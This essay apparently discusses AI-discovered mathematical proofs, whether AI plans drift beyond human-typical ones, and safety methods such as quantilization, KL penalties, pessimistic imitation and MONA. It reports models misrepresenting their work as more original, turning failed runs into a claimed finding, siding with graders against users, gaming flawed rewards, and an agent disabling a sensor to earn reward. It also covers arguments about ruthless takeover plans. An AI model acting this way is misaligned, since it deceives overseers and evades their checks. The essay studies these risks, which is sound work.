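In 2026, language models solved several mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. A proof is a plan for getting from known facts to a theorem, and experts or proof-checking software can verify whether it works. These solutions are therefore the best place to look for plans that people had missed.

### What would count as a new plan?

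A standard method can produce a new result. Multiplying two random 50-digit numbers by the method taught in primary school will probably give a product that nobody has written down before. Similarly, a model could produce many new results from human-typical plans by applying standard methods more persistently than people do.

Experts' surprise doesn't always mean that a model found a new approach, because they may be surprised by the answer and not the method. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry by Paul Erdős. Nine mathematicians commented on the result in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues. One of them, Timothy Gowers, first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He felt "a big relief" when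 he learned that it was a disproof, because a model might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Thomas Bloom was also less surprised once he learned that it was a counterexample, and even less surprised once he saw how it worked.

It is hard to confirm that a plan has no precedent, because a literature search misses unpublished ideas. Finding a plan with no published precedent is easy, since most combinations of known techniques, including useless ones, have never appeared in print. The number of years a problem has stood open can also be a misleading measure of how hard people looked for the solution. The unit distance conjecture was 80 years old, but Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove it, and it was false.

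Low probability under a base model is the closest measure of "not human-typical". But any particular long proof has low probability, so researchers would have to group proofs by their central idea and estimate each group's probability. People outside OpenAI can't do this for its internal models.

Gowers describes a measure that avoids some of these problems. Take the shortest sequence of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and suppose it is *k* bits long. An expert without the hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible sequences, so the difficulty is roughly

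2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*

where *t* is the time needed to reconstruct the proof. Surprising hints should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" is worth one bit to an expert who thinks the conjecture is as likely to be false as true, but 4.3 bits to one who gives that a 5% chance. This amounts to counting bits of selection with experts as the baseline. Nobody has calculated *k* for a real proof, and Gowers calls his own estimates wild speculation.

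### The unit distance problem

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitably scaled square grid has slightly more than *n* such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement has many more, meaning that for any fixed *ε* above zero, the number stays below *n*<sup>1+*ε*</sup> once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more than *n*<sup>1+*ε*</sup> such pairs for one fixed *ε* above zero and arbitrarily large *n*.

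Each point in Erdős's grid can represent a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. A circle around one grid point passes through many others if its squared radius is a product of many suitable primes, such as 5, 13 and 17. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems, called number fields.

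Each field has a size *f* that grows along the sequence. The construction picks points in a space with *f* complex dimensions and then projects them onto the plane. For some constants *A* and *B*,

number of points *n* ≤ *A*<sup>*f*</sup>

2 × number of unit distances ≥ *B*<sup>*f*</sup>

If *B* is larger than *A*, twice the number of unit distances is at least *n* raised to the power log *B* / log *A*, and this exponent is greater than 1. The hard part is finding fields that keep *B* above *A* as *f* grows.

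In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the exponent 1 + *ε* is about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, so *n*<sup>1+*ε*</sup> reaches 2*n* only when *n* has about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits. Nobody could have noticed such an effect by arranging points on a computer and counting pairs, so the model had to search among arguments.

Most of the parts already existed. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build infinite sequences of fields with the right properties, and coding theorists had used such sequences since the 1980s. The argument that produces many unit distances resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new step was to let the size of the field grow without limit in this problem.

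Will Sawin explains that this step was hard to see because the natural generalization of Erdős's grid, which uses one larger field and more primes, gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one chooses. Nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. An evolutionary loop that scored finished constructions would have had the same problem, because trying one fixed field after another would not have improved the score.

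Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying fields of limited size. He had thought of increasing the size, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working on such approaches without getting overwhelmed.

Bloom lists four things that a good mathematician would have needed to do: spend significant time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe in generalizing the grid to other number fields, and know enough of the relevant theory. No single condition is very unusual, but the combination could be rare. If, hypothetically, one mathematician in twenty met each condition, independently of the others, one in 160,000 (about 17 bits) would meet all four.

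Given the problem, the model produced the proof in one go without human help. People then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to improve the exposition. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and reports that the model spent most of it trying to construct a counterexample. It went quickly through a wide range of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. This looks like search in written reasoning, because the model dropped most candidates and developed one. Gowers notes that further thinking may lie behind each written step.

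This is good evidence that a model can find a plan experts would rarely propose, though the plan wasn't far from what experts know. Gowers thinks the list of necessary hints is fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalize the best known construction, and try fields of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated earlier proof on a related problem about distances would have needed many more. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them a month earlier to look for one, but nobody had a reason to ask.

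### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant is a number calculated at each point, and the map can be reversed near any point where that number isn't zero. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number at every point, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

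In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X. Alpöge had found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens, in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three values:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

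2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point.

The mathematician Terence Tao analyzed the example on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Checking it takes a short calculation, but finding it by brute force looks very unlikely. The determinant of a map of this degree would normally have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which have to cancel, and each of the map's three parts has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

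Mathematicians then found a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic and multiplication can't be reversed globally. It is still reversible locally, because a small change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root came from the linear polynomial.

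This map doesn't yet go from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself. Tao fixes the scale of the polynomials and restricts the cubics to a flat slice. For the right slice, the remaining pairs can be described by three free coordinates, using only polynomials. Tao calls this a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it, although the ingredients are classical algebra.

Tao's account doesn't explain how the model found the map. The model might have started from the geometric idea, or it might have assumed a form restrictive enough for a computer to solve the remaining equations. The human contribution is also unclear. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. So the case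 shows that a person working with a model found something people had missed for more than 80 years, but it reveals little about how the model searched.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth can blow up, meaning that it reaches infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. Its core shrinks and speeds up while its energy stays finite. The main terms in the equations become enormous but nearly cancel, leaving a smooth force.

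The broad strategy came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Each layer of this "infinite cascade" needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. The prize problem requires a smooth force, so the remaining step was to build a similar cascade whose total force was smooth. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

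People also steered the search. OpenAI staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, two asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and two asking for a disproof, so no agent had to come up with the idea of trying the version with an outside force. The staff also set some easier problems, including blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force in about 50 hours.

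The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents from the other problems to it and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, then used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Formal checking took another 17 hours.

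The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. Much of this was presumably search, but people helped narrow it by allocating the agents, picking an intermediate goal and arranging for the groups to share results. In May, Gowers had predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. Navier–Stokes was not easy, but its solution is weaker evidence than the unit distance proof that models can find new kinds of approach, because its approach was already in the literature.

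### Where did the method come from?

A dispute over the proof's origins makes it harder to judge how much the model contributed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's program, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 22 they had a formally checked proof of blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They announced it the night before OpenAI's announcement.

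Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method, according to Scientific American. Buckmaster argued that hardly anyone else was pursuing the forced version and that a model wouldn't find this route within days if given only the problem statement. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether the model had trained on the drafts. But Buckmaster also acknowledged not knowing whether OpenAI had used the data.

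OpenAI confirms that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way from the pair. Scientific American reports that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. That similarity alone doesn't show copying, since the pair and the model could both draw on the same published papers, and the agents could read a cached copy of the internet.

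The dispute affects how much of the model's work was new, because the pair had already made the outside force smooth for the Euler equations. If the model had learned from their drafts, its own step would have been the shorter one from a fluid without viscosity to one with it. According to *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, Tao thought the pair's method was in principle not far from Navier–Stokes. If the model hadn't seen the drafts, it found the smooth force by itself, within a strategy that people had published. Its solution to the Euler problem without an outside force may be better evidence of originality, because OpenAI says both that result and its method differed from the pair's.

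### Conventional behaviour in research

Models look much less inventive in other research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a technique for training language models. Each model could use up to 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared the models' results with those of a paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. In that paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

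OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human technique's gains, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much its method slowed training. The improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both described their methods as more original than they were.

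The comparison covers only one human discovery, and it tests execution as well as ideas. Newer models that were probably trained on the human paper also failed to match its results, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. A model could therefore have a good idea and still fail because it couldn't make the idea work.

Epoch's tests on its own staff's tasks support the same conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

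*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, which is closer to sampling than to search. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference may lead a model to stop searching early, because it already rates its first plan as good enough.

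### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Some of the advantages that helped with the unit distance problem should also help with other problems. A model can work on a neglected question in business as easily as one in geometry, and its training text covers fields that a particular manager or official has never studied. Both advantages should produce some unfamiliar combinations of ideas.

The model also went against a widely held belief and persisted with an approach that looked unpromising. In mathematics, a failed counterexample wastes computing time but harms nobody. In business or politics, where plans are hard to test, a model that is trying to succeed will often do better by following the consensus.

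Reports of discoveries also leave out the failures. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the best autonomous results came from running models on lists of problems, only some of which the models solved. Wood notes that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. If a model solves 1% of 1,000 open problems, the public sees ten discoveries, and the 990 failed attempts do little damage. If a company follows a model's unconventional advice with the same success rate, the advice will fail 99 times in 100.

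Machine learning research is an intermediate case, because an experiment produces a score, but the score is noisy and takes hours of processor time. The models in Epoch's test fell back on earlier methods and lucky reruns, as expected if the quality of the check limits how far a model can usefully depart from convention. But the comparison with mathematics is confounded, because OpenAI used stronger internal models there and, for Navier–Stokes, thousands of agents.

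Computer security is closer to mathematics in some respects, because an attacker can test in seconds whether a piece of code breaks into a copy of the target software, and can repeat the test thousands of times. A model can use these tests to search for technical attacks that nobody has thought of. Whether a whole operation succeeds also depends on when the defenders notice and how they respond, which the attacker may be able to test only once. We should therefore expect models to find unusual techniques before they plan unusual operations.

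Business and political decisions also vary in how easily plans can be tested. A company can try thousands of advertisements or simulate thousands of delivery routes and measure the results, so a model may soon find plans that the company's managers wouldn't have considered. For a merger or an election strategy, there are few comparable cases and no second attempt. A model proposing an unusual plan for either would have to rely mostly on its own judgement, and in Epoch's tests models favoured their own work over better work by people.

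## Are human-typical plans safer, and can a planner be kept near them?

Some AI safety researchers hope that a model will be fairly safe as long as its plans resemble human ones, often because they believe that most plans outside the human range are dangerous, at least when the goal is very hard.

### Bensinger's argument about the space of plans

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defended that belief in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines picking a plan at random from everything that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer).

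Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. Achieving such a hard goal usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do great damage. Gathering resources and removing threats help with almost any goal, so the plan is more likely to succeed if it includes them. People use resources that could go toward the plan, and they might interfere with it, for instance by building a rival AI. The plan would therefore be dangerous even if its author weren't hostile.

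This is an argument about conditional probability. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 10,000 is ruthless, meaning that it seizes resources and disables opposition.

| Goal | Ordinary plans that succeed | Ruthless plans that succeed | Ruthless share of successful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 60% | 0.012% |
| Very hard | 0.001% | 50% | 83% |

For the easy goal, looking only at successful plans hardly changes the share that are ruthless. For the very hard goal, it removes nearly all the ordinary plans. But the starting share of ruthless plans matters just as much. If only one plan in 10 million is ruthless to begin with, the ruthless share of successful plans for the very hard goal falls from 83% to 0.5%.

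### Which distribution do the plans come from?

Several replies to Bensinger's essay concern that starting share. The AI researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that any way of producing plans amounts to random sampling from some distribution, so the argument needs a claim about how an AI's distribution differs from the human one. The commenter dxu thought it was enough that they differ, because an arbitrary distribution is unlikely to favour the same plans as ours. Pope answered that people's learning biases also differ without making them all deadly enemies, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases.

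Another commenter noted that developers can ask a model how it predicts a person would achieve the goal, and then follow that plan, which draws on a very different set of plans. Some readers also didn't see why ruthless plans should dominate even in Bensinger's own distribution. A plan to take over the world may be longer than a modest plan that also works. A planner that maximizes its chance of success would still favour the takeover, but one that accepts the first plan that looks good enough might never consider it.

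One critic called the argument mostly circular, because the shortest plan for something so hard is probably to run a powerful AI and do what it says. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how the plan destroys the world. The critic also doubted that we can learn much about AI in practice from such strange spaces of plans. That doubt seems right for language models, which don't draw from the shortest plans that work.

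Bensinger had anticipated the point about imitation. He wasn't sure that systems like GPT could ever do something like whole-brain emulation. If they did, he expected them to be alien optimization processes that happen to be good at imitating people, because a system can model humans without being human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

Like Yudkowsky's actress, this is about how a model computes, not what it writes. If the plans it writes are human-typical, they won't achieve superhuman goals. Anyone who wants a plan that works has to select for success, through training, search or the prompt, which moves the planner towards the bottom row of the table. Bensinger's argument is therefore weak for tasks that people already do well, and gets stronger as ordinary plans become less likely to succeed.

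### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes, who attributes nearly all of language models' ability to imitation, reached a similar conclusion in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Byrnes thinks an AI could find actions good enough to build innovative companies or invent new sciences in only two ways. It can imitate skilled people, or it can want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about. He calls the second consequentialism.

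He argues that such a search is ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it. If the objective is that a person should be happy, the search may suggest drugging them. A rule that lying is bad turns into a rule that getting caught is bad. This leads to a dilemma:

- Either language models keep relying on imitation. Then they never get far beyond what people have written, and a different kind of AI becomes superintelligent through consequentialism.
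- Or someone gives language models the full power of consequentialism, and they become ruthless themselves.

To explain why imitation isn't enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity passed a similar test when it developed science and industry without outside help. The models would have to choose which new ideas to keep by whether they achieve something, because errors would compound if the models kept whatever seemed right. After centuries of such selection, what they learned in pretraining would have little influence on them.

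Commenters objected that people are consequentialist enough to build a civilization, yet most aren't ruthless. A model that imitates people might pick up their goals and social instincts along with their skills, and these might guide what it learns next. One commenter thought there was an over 50% chance that developers could keep such a model nice by training its character throughout. Byrnes doubts that it would stay nice under unlimited learning. He thinks people's kindness comes from innate drives that nobody yet knows how to build into an AI.

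He also said he would definitely be confused if a model trained by RLVR alone, without pretraining, were not ruthless. He might be confused if a model that wasn't ruthless produced answers with a probability of around 10<sup>−100</sup> under its base model. The RLVR studies were far from these conditions, since most of the solutions they examined were within the base model's reach. Byrnes's view therefore predicts that today's models will mostly behave decently, so their doing so is little evidence against it.

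The dilemma leaves out the middle ground. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture combined a long search with techniques it had learned from people, and proved something people had not. Byrnes himself has no objection to using ruthless search to play chess or design chips. The important question is how much search developers can add, and on what kinds of task, before a model loses the restraint it learned by imitating people. Nobody has measured this, but a model may lose that restraint before it is superintelligent. In the run without safety training that Højmark and colleagues studied, later versions of o3 already sided with the grader against users and developers more than earlier versions did.

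### Are typical plans safe?

A planner that imitates people won't necessarily be restrained, because people also plan fraud, burglary and coups, and the training text is full of examples. One of Byrnes's commenters cited Caesar's war in Gaul, the Belgian Congo and factory farming as examples of human cruelty. Byrnes replied that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath, but he agreed that an AI without sociopathic traits could still be callous and cruel towards people.

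Whether a plan is typical also depends on the situation. A coup is an unusual plan for a dentist but a much more common one for a general who has loyal troops under a failing government. Byrnes points out that Stalin gained control over 200 million people with one human-level mind. A model that manages a company's accounts or runs as thousands of copies may be in a position that few people have held, so we can't infer from most people's good behaviour what plans would be typical there.

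Rare harms also add up. Suppose people in a certain position embezzle money in one case in 100,000, and a model copies this rate exactly. If it handles 10 million such cases a day, it will embezzle about 100 times a day. Copies of the model may also all respond to the same opportunity in the same way, whereas a bank's employees have different motives and watch one another.

Typical plans are easier to oversee. Auditors and police know the usual kinds of fraud, and a supervisor can predict roughly what a familiar plan will do. A harmful plan that nobody has thought of may get past all of them. Staying close to human plans therefore protects better against surprises than against ordinary wrongdoing. Even that protection weakens when a model carries out an ordinary plan thousands of times faster than a person could.

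### Quantilizers

If human-typical plans are safe enough, a planner could choose from the best of them without looking for the best plan of all. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, turned this idea into an exact method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. It starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as how likely a person is to carry out each one.
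2. It ranks the plans by how well they should serve the goal.
3. It keeps only the best-ranked plans, which together make up a fraction *q* of the trusted distribution's probability.
4. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a planner that always picks the best plan the distribution contains. In the ferry example with *q* = 1/1,000, the best thousandth of the distribution is made up of the ferry (0.01%) and some of the tunnel trips (0.09%). The quantilizer therefore proposes the ferry 10% of the time and the tunnel 90%.

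The method's appeal is a guarantee about harm. Write *D*(*a*) for the trusted distribution's probability of plan *a*, *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's, and *c*(*a*) for the harm the plan does, which is never negative. Keeping a fraction *q* of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies each surviving plan's probability by 1/*q*, so *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

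expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

This bound doesn't depend on the ranking, so it holds even if the ranking puts disastrous plans at the top. No plan gains more than log₂(1/*q*) bits of selection, which is about 10 bits for *q* = 1/1,000.

A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, asked why the method picks at random instead of always taking the plan at the 95th percentile. That plan might be harmful, and always choosing it would raise its probability from almost nothing to 1, which would break the guarantee. Taylor also proved that if we know only that the trusted distribution does limited harm on average, no method can score higher than quantilizing with the same worst-case guarantee.

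### What happens after 10,000 uses

Suppose a plan from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 is then guaranteed to have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. That risk may be acceptable for a single important decision, but less so for a widely used system that makes many decisions.

| Planner | Risk per use | Risk over 10,000 uses |
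|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 0.0001% | About 1% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 1/10 | At most 0.001% | At most 10% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 | At most 0.1% | No guarantee |

In the last row, the bound allows ten expected disasters, so it doesn't rule out that at least one is certain to happen. If every use independently carried the maximum risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 99.995%. The true risk could be far lower, because the maximum applies only if every disastrous plan ranks near the top. If harm were unrelated to the ranking, selection wouldn't increase the risk.

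Quantilizing each action separately gives weaker protection against harms that build up over several decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of one in 1,000 under the trusted distribution, so that it happens once in a billion tries. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately with *q* = 1/100 could make each one 100 times likelier. The disaster would then be a million times likelier and happen once in 1,000 tries. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

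The same bound applies to best-of-*n* selection, with *n* in place of 1/*q*, because it can't make any plan more than *n* times as likely. The expected harm from choosing the best of 1,000 plans is therefore at most 1,000 times that of a single sample. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-*n* as a simpler method that works almost as well as quantilization.

The bound doesn't extend to searches that select repeatedly. In the earlier example of tree search over ten steps, a reliable judge made each step 20 times more likely, and the whole plan about 10<sup>13</sup> times more likely. If the judge had favoured the steps of a harmful plan, it would have raised that plan's probability by the same factor. Evolutionary loops and teams of agents also build on plans they have already selected. The bound is therefore least useful for the searches that reach furthest from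 typical plans.

### Quantilizing towards a very hard goal

A quantilizer can't avoid the problem in Bensinger's argument. For the very hard goal in the first table, one plan in 10,000 is ruthless. If the quantilizer ranks plans by their chance of success, then with *q* = 1/10,000 it picks a ruthless plan every time. With *q* = 1/100, it picks a ruthless plan only 1% of the time, but it achieves the goal in only about 0.5% of attempts, nearly always by a ruthless plan. No value of *q* makes it both successful and safe, because the trusted distribution contains hardly any safe plans that work.

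The outcome also depends on where the trusted distribution comes from. A very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves nothing to choose from. A language model offers more variety, but it was trained partly on fiction, where people do many things that real people don't. MIRI hoped that a quantilizer would avoid handing its task to a more ruthless AI, because this would be very unlikely under the distribution. Today many people delegate work to AI agents, so a distribution learned from them will include delegation to AI.

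Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers that learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better on the true goal than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. Compared with simple imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did clearly better on the robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on a driving task and a pinball game.

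Carey also showed that the guarantee depends on the kind of error in the score. Quantilizing is safest if the score can greatly overrate a plan but underrate it only by a limited amount. If the errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. The pinball game was the only task that met the condition for quantilizing, so the theory didn't predict where the method would work best.

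Quantilization has had little practical use. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, an author of a related proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thought building one from a language model shouldn't be hard, but expected it to perform too poorly to be useful.

### The penalty for drifting from the base model

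Developers more often use the drift penalty described earlier, which subtracts *β* from the reward for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. The best possible model under this penalty has each answer's base probability multiplied by exp(reward/*β*), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base model's behaviour while tilting it towards reward.

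If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, this formula makes no answer more than exp(1/*β*) times as likely as it was under the base model, so a perfectly trained model satisfies the same kind of bound as a quantilizer. For *β* = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Without a limit on rewards, no such bound applies, because the KL divergence is an average. Suppose a model behaves exactly like its base model 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives one particular answer that the base model would give once in a trillion attempts. That answer is now a billion times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.02 nats.

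Whether training exploits this depends on how large the errors in the reward can get. If they follow a bell curve, a one-in-a-trillion error is about seven standard deviations. If the model gives the answer with that error 0.1% of the time, its average reward rises by 0.007 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Making moderately better answers a little more common raises the average by 0.2 standard deviations at the same divergence, so training favors that change instead.

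Some quantities, such as the sizes of financial losses, have much more extreme outliers. Suppose one answer in *N* has an error of at least *N*, for every *N*. A one-in-a-trillion answer then has an error of about a trillion, and giving it 0.1% of the time raises the average reward by about a billion, even though the other 99.9% of answers are no better than before.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors are light-tailed, like the bell curve, loosening the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful. If they are heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it, and "catastrophic" here means only that training achieves nothing.

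Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world. A reward from an automatic check that gives only 0 or 1 can't have such errors, but a reward equal to the money an agent earns could.

### An imitation can permit what people would never do

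Even a tight limit on drift may fail, because it measures distance from a model of people and not from people themselves. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and favours simple ones. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions that people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make these actions more likely.

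For every explanation of how people behave, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. If describing this change takes 30 extra bits, the imitator gives the variant 2<sup>−30</sup> times the weight of the original. Both fit the data from before the event equally well, so more of that data doesn't change the ratio. Once the event happens, a trained model can switch to pursuing reward for any length of time while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at or below 30 bits, or about 21 nats.

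More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this to how self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral, by having it continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A copy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and earned reward when a classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. The researchers gave it a KL divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

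With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Falling silent used much of the budget, but once both were silent, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. The trained teacher therefore probably differed more from real people than from the model of them. The effect didn't weaken in longer conversations, because the penalty for falling silent applied only once. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat one 85% of the time and over the 20-nat one 89%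 of the time.

A silent teacher is useless but not dangerous, and the experiment doesn't test the claim that plans for seizing control of the reward are simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too weak to show the full failure. But their result also matters for quantilizers and best-of-*n* selection, because the bounds for these methods multiply the risk from the model that imitates people. Even if the risk from people is one in a million, the model's could be higher.

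### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ideal imitator with a pessimistic one. It considers several plausible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In this invented example, two explanations disagree about what an employee would do about an unpaid bill:

| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Average | Lowest |
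|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Phone the customer | 30% | 45% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Threaten the customer | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

An imitator that weighs both explanations equally gives threats a probability of 2.5%, which training could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives them zero, so a model with a finite KL divergence from it can never make threats. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to only 80%, and it asks a person for help in the remaining 20% of cases.

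If the true explanation is among those it considers, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action, so a limit on divergence from it is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Its requests for help also become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues also concede that staying this close to human behaviour could limit how far a system can surpass people, though they expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance".

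### Approving each step in advance

Google DeepMind researchers proposed another approach, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It allows unusual plans as long as an overseer can see the point of each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action likelier if it leads to reward later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA removes this effect by rewarding each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer judges it to be, before anyone knows how the plan turns out.

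Suppose an agent can earn a high score by disabling a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have detected. Ordinary training reinforces disabling the sensor because the high score follows. Under MONA, the later score doesn't count towards that first step, so the agent has no incentive to disable the sensor unless the overseer approves. An overseer who sees no good reason for the step can withhold approval without recognizing the trick.

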